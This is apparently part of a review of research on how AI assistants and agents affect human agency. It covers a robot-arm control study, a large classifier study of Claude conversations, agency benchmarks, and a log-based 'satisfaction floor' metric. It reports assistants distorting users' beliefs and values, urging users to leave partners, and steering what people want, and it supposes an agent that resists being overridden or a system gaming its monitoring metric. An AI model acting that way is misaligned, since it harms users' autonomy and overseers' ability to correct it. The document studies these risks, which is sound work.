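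So people didn't always want the most control, and were willing to give it up when little could go wrong. That is a good reason for designers not to maximise the feeling of control everywhere. The study can't show whether people's preferences follow performance, because nobody operated a robot and the researchers measured no task results. The participants were all between 18 and 34, and 18 of the 21 were women. The researchers also didn't ask any mothers whether they would feel in control with a robot that their child had programmed to play board games with them.

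### Feeling in control while losing influence

In the robot-arm study, people felt less control when they had less. But someone's influence can also shrink while their feeling of control stays the same. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that this is likely to happen with very capable AI systems. On this account, evolution gave people a feeling of control because it was usually a good guide to real influence. An AI system that affects what people intend could make the feeling unreliable. People would still choose what they wanted and get it, so nothing would feel wrong, even though the system had helped determine what they wanted.

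The argument comes with a small simulation of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions whose values drift at random. An AI system suggests the best action and slightly raises its value, with an effect only 1/200 as strong as the random changes. After 10,000 steps, the person nearly always chooses the same action and collects more reward than without the AI system.

A push this weak can have a large effect because it keeps going in the same direction, while random changes partly cancel. Suppose each random change is 1 unit up or down. After 10,000 steps, these changes typically add up to about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. If the AI system always favours the same action, its pushes of 1/200 of a unit add up to 50 units, half as much as the random changes.

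But the simulation doesn't model the feeling of control, so it can't show that this feeling would survive. It also doesn't clearly show a loss of options. The person chooses one action because it now has a higher value, much as Ben always leaves by his favourite door, and the other three actions are still available. The person would lose options if the AI system then removed the actions that nobody used.

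The robot-arm study gives some evidence against the strongest form of the argument. Participants felt less in control at high α even though the robot was taking them exactly where they wanted to go, but they could see that the arm wasn't following the joystick. An assistant that leads someone to ask for something different would produce no such mismatch, and the comparator model predicts that the person would feel no loss of control.

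An experiment could test this by varying the two kinds of control separately. Participants would plan an afternoon's work with a scheduling assistant. For half of them, the assistant would recommend a plan before they had stated any wishes. For half of each group, chosen at random, it would also fill some of the slots they didn't ask for, without telling them. The evaluator would measure felt control, then assign everyone a surprise goal that needed one of those slots. If the argument is right, the people with fewer slots would succeed less often but report about as much control as the others, particularly when the assistant had recommended a plan first. If they succeeded less often and had also reported less control, felt control would be a better warning of lost options than the argument implies. Participants would need a full explanation afterwards because the assistant would have misled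 some of them.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's language-model assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic. The team used software that groups and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read what users wrote.

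They say an interaction disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Disempowerment in this sense is different from a loss of options. Suppose a person asks an assistant to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment misrepresents what they think. The definition counts this as disempowerment, even though the person has lost no options because they could still write another comment. Conversely, Ben can be shut in his workshop without being disempowered in this sense, as long as he knows the door is blocked and acts on his own values with the options he has left.

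The classification worked in stages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks:

- distorted beliefs, for example when the assistant confirms a delusion
- distorted value judgements, for example when the user relies on the assistant to decide what is right
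- distorted actions, for example when the user hands over many personal decisions and sends messages exactly as the assistant wrote them

It also rated four conditions that might worsen the risks: emotional attachment, dependence on the assistant, treating it as an authority, and personal vulnerability. Where a risk was moderate or severe, the model checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user expressing regret.

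Severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe risk was less common for value judgements and actions, but both rates were above 1 in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe risk was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software development (below 1 per cent). Software made up about 40 per cent of the conversations, so an overall average would hide this difference.

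Signs of actual harm were rarer. The model found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some of these users had sent a message the assistant drafted and then complained that it didn't sound like them. The model probably missed many cases, since people don't always return to tell the assistant they regret something.

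The figures for rare events depend heavily on the classifier. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076 per cent is about 1,140. If the models wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, they would produce about 750 false positives. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of those given by human raters. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers say that the rates are not precise estimates, and the comparison between topics is probably more reliable than any single rate.

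### Users liked many of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Even users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but regret was one of the main signs used to identify these cases, so unhappy users were likely to be over-represented.

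An assistant may therefore have misled a happy user, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction scores. High scores don't show that users preferred the misleading replies, because they weren't given an alternative. For instance, someone may give a thumbs-up because the assistant was kind during a bad week.

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify a single cause. The rise may be partly because the kinds of people who left ratings changed, or because users became more willing to discuss personal problems.

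Developers often train an assistant with a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. To test whether this would reduce the risk of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a judgement or decision. They generated 32 replies to each and had a preference model choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

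Sharma and colleagues don't measure what happens to people outside the conversation. They leave to future work how users disempower other users through AI and how AI narrows the actions open to people. But other people come up often in the data, and the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In one group of conversations, the assistant called users' partners "manipulative" or "toxic" and told the users to leave them, though the partners had no chance to give their side.

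A transcript from one person can't show what another person could have done. To study the overbooked meeting rooms, an evaluator would need to record requests from the whole team, including meetings that people gave up trying to arrange.

### Benchmarks for how assistants reply

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test assistants before anyone uses them. The benchmark covers six behaviours:

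- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- deferring important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

Language models write simulated user requests, check that each one suits the behaviour it is meant to test, and then evaluate the assistants' replies. This makes the benchmark easy to extend, but the scores depend on one model's judgement of another.

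In September 2025, Sturgeon and colleagues reported that AI assistants showed low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better, and better instruction-following did not appear to solve the problem. The assistants tested have since had several successors, so the results are a poor guide to which developer does best now.

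A high score also doesn't guarantee that people can do more. A clarifying question may prevent a mistake, but Heitzig and Potham calculated that asking for confirmation twice can leave a person worse off than asking once. An assistant that insists on teaching someone who only wants an answer may encourage learning at the expense of that person's choice. The benchmark measures behaviours that should support agency, but evaluators still have to check with people whether they do.

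Several newer projects extend this kind of testing. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers both harmful and supportive behaviour in conversations with many turns. Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* introduces a benchmark for assistants that replace a person's own thinking when that person asks for emotional support.

*HAS-Bench* (2026) varies how much a simulated user takes part in a task. It compares three of five possible levels, including an equal partnership and one where the user takes more initiative, and records the number of turns and human steps. It omits the level at which the human is in continuous control, so it can't detect an agent that works well as a partner but resists when someone wants to take over.

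### A check that runs on interaction logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a way to warn operators of a deployed system that people are losing control over the results. Their measure, which they call a satisfaction floor, is a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that events carry about what a person wanted. Computing it requires only logs and some labels.

The operator lists N possible goals and divides the log into sessions, each with one intended goal. P is the share of sessions in which the person got what they intended. K is the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfied, whether or not anyone intended them. A session picked without regard to the person's goal would satisfy that goal with probability q = K/N. The floor is

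P × log2(P / q) + (1 − P) × log2((1 − P) / (1 − q))

This measures how far the success rate is from chance. Suppose there are four goals and each session satisfies exactly one, so q = 0.25.

| Success rate | Satisfaction floor (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 80% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

At 80 per cent, the floor is 0.8 × log2(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 × log2(0.2/0.75) = 1.34 − 0.38 = 0.96 bits. With only 100 sessions, an observed rate of 80 per cent is compatible with true rates from about 72 to 88 per cent, so the floor could be from about 0.70 to 1.28 bits.

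The bottom of the table shows why the floor is misleading on its own. Someone who never gets what they want has a floor twice as high as someone who succeeds half the time. This happens because, if the system always delivers something other than the intended goal, an observer who sees which goal came true can rule it out as the intended one. The floor therefore counts any departure from chance, including success rates below chance. An operator should report P and q next to the floor, and treat any success rate below q as a failure, regardless of the floor.

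The floor can also be too low. If the cart delivers all four tools to Ana every time, she gets whichever one she wants, but her goal makes no difference to what happens. P and q are both 1, so the floor is zero. A low floor is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that someone has lost anything.

### What the labels have to contain

For every session, the operator needs to know which goal the person was pursuing and which of the listed goals the session satisfied. Software can often work out the satisfied goals from the log, for instance by checking whether a team got a room for an hour before Friday. The person's own goal is harder to identify, because inferring it from what they finally accepted would make almost every session count as a success. Asking people at the start is better, but someone who has learned that the large room is never free may no longer ask for it, so the success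 rate could rise as people's options shrink. Occasional sessions with assigned goals would help detect this.

The formula also assumes that the goals are equally common. Suppose 90 per cent of people want the same room, and the scheduler gives everyone that room whatever they ask for. Then p is 0.9 and q is 0.25, which gives a floor of 1.37 bits. But the result is always the same, so it carries no information about anyone's goal. If the operator weights the four goals equally, the success rate becomes 25 per cent and the floor is correctly zero.

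Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor to monitor a system, not to reward it during training, because rewarding a system for scoring well on a measure makes the measure unreliable. For example, a scheduler could learn to steer people towards stating goals that are easy to satisfy. The operator should also calculate the rates separately for bystanders, since a combined log can look acceptable even when one group gets every room.

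### A checklist for judging an agent

| What to check | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Assign random goals to users and bystanders, and compare their success with the agent and under a reference policy. | The user does better while a bystander can do less, as in Disempower-Grid. |
| Include goals that people have stopped pursuing. | People have given up on a blocked door, so ordinary use no longer shows the loss. |
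| Repeat the comparison with a second reference, and compare one reference with itself. | The verdict depends on the choice of reference or is only noise. |
| Ask people about felt control separately from recording what they achieved. | The agent improves results but leaves people feeling that they are no longer in charge, as with the robot arm. |
| Have people interrupt the agent, override it and ask it to move. | The agent cooperates only while the person wants what it expects. |
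| Start adjustable settings at random values. | The evaluator mistakes acceptance of a default for a preference. |
| Watch who gives way as people get used to the agent. | The score recovers because people have learned to keep out of its way, as in Overcooked. |
| Report results for each person, task and place before averaging. | The agent restricts the same few people every time. |
| In logs, compare success with chance for each goal. | Controls do the opposite of what people intend, or everyone gets the same result whatever they ask for. |
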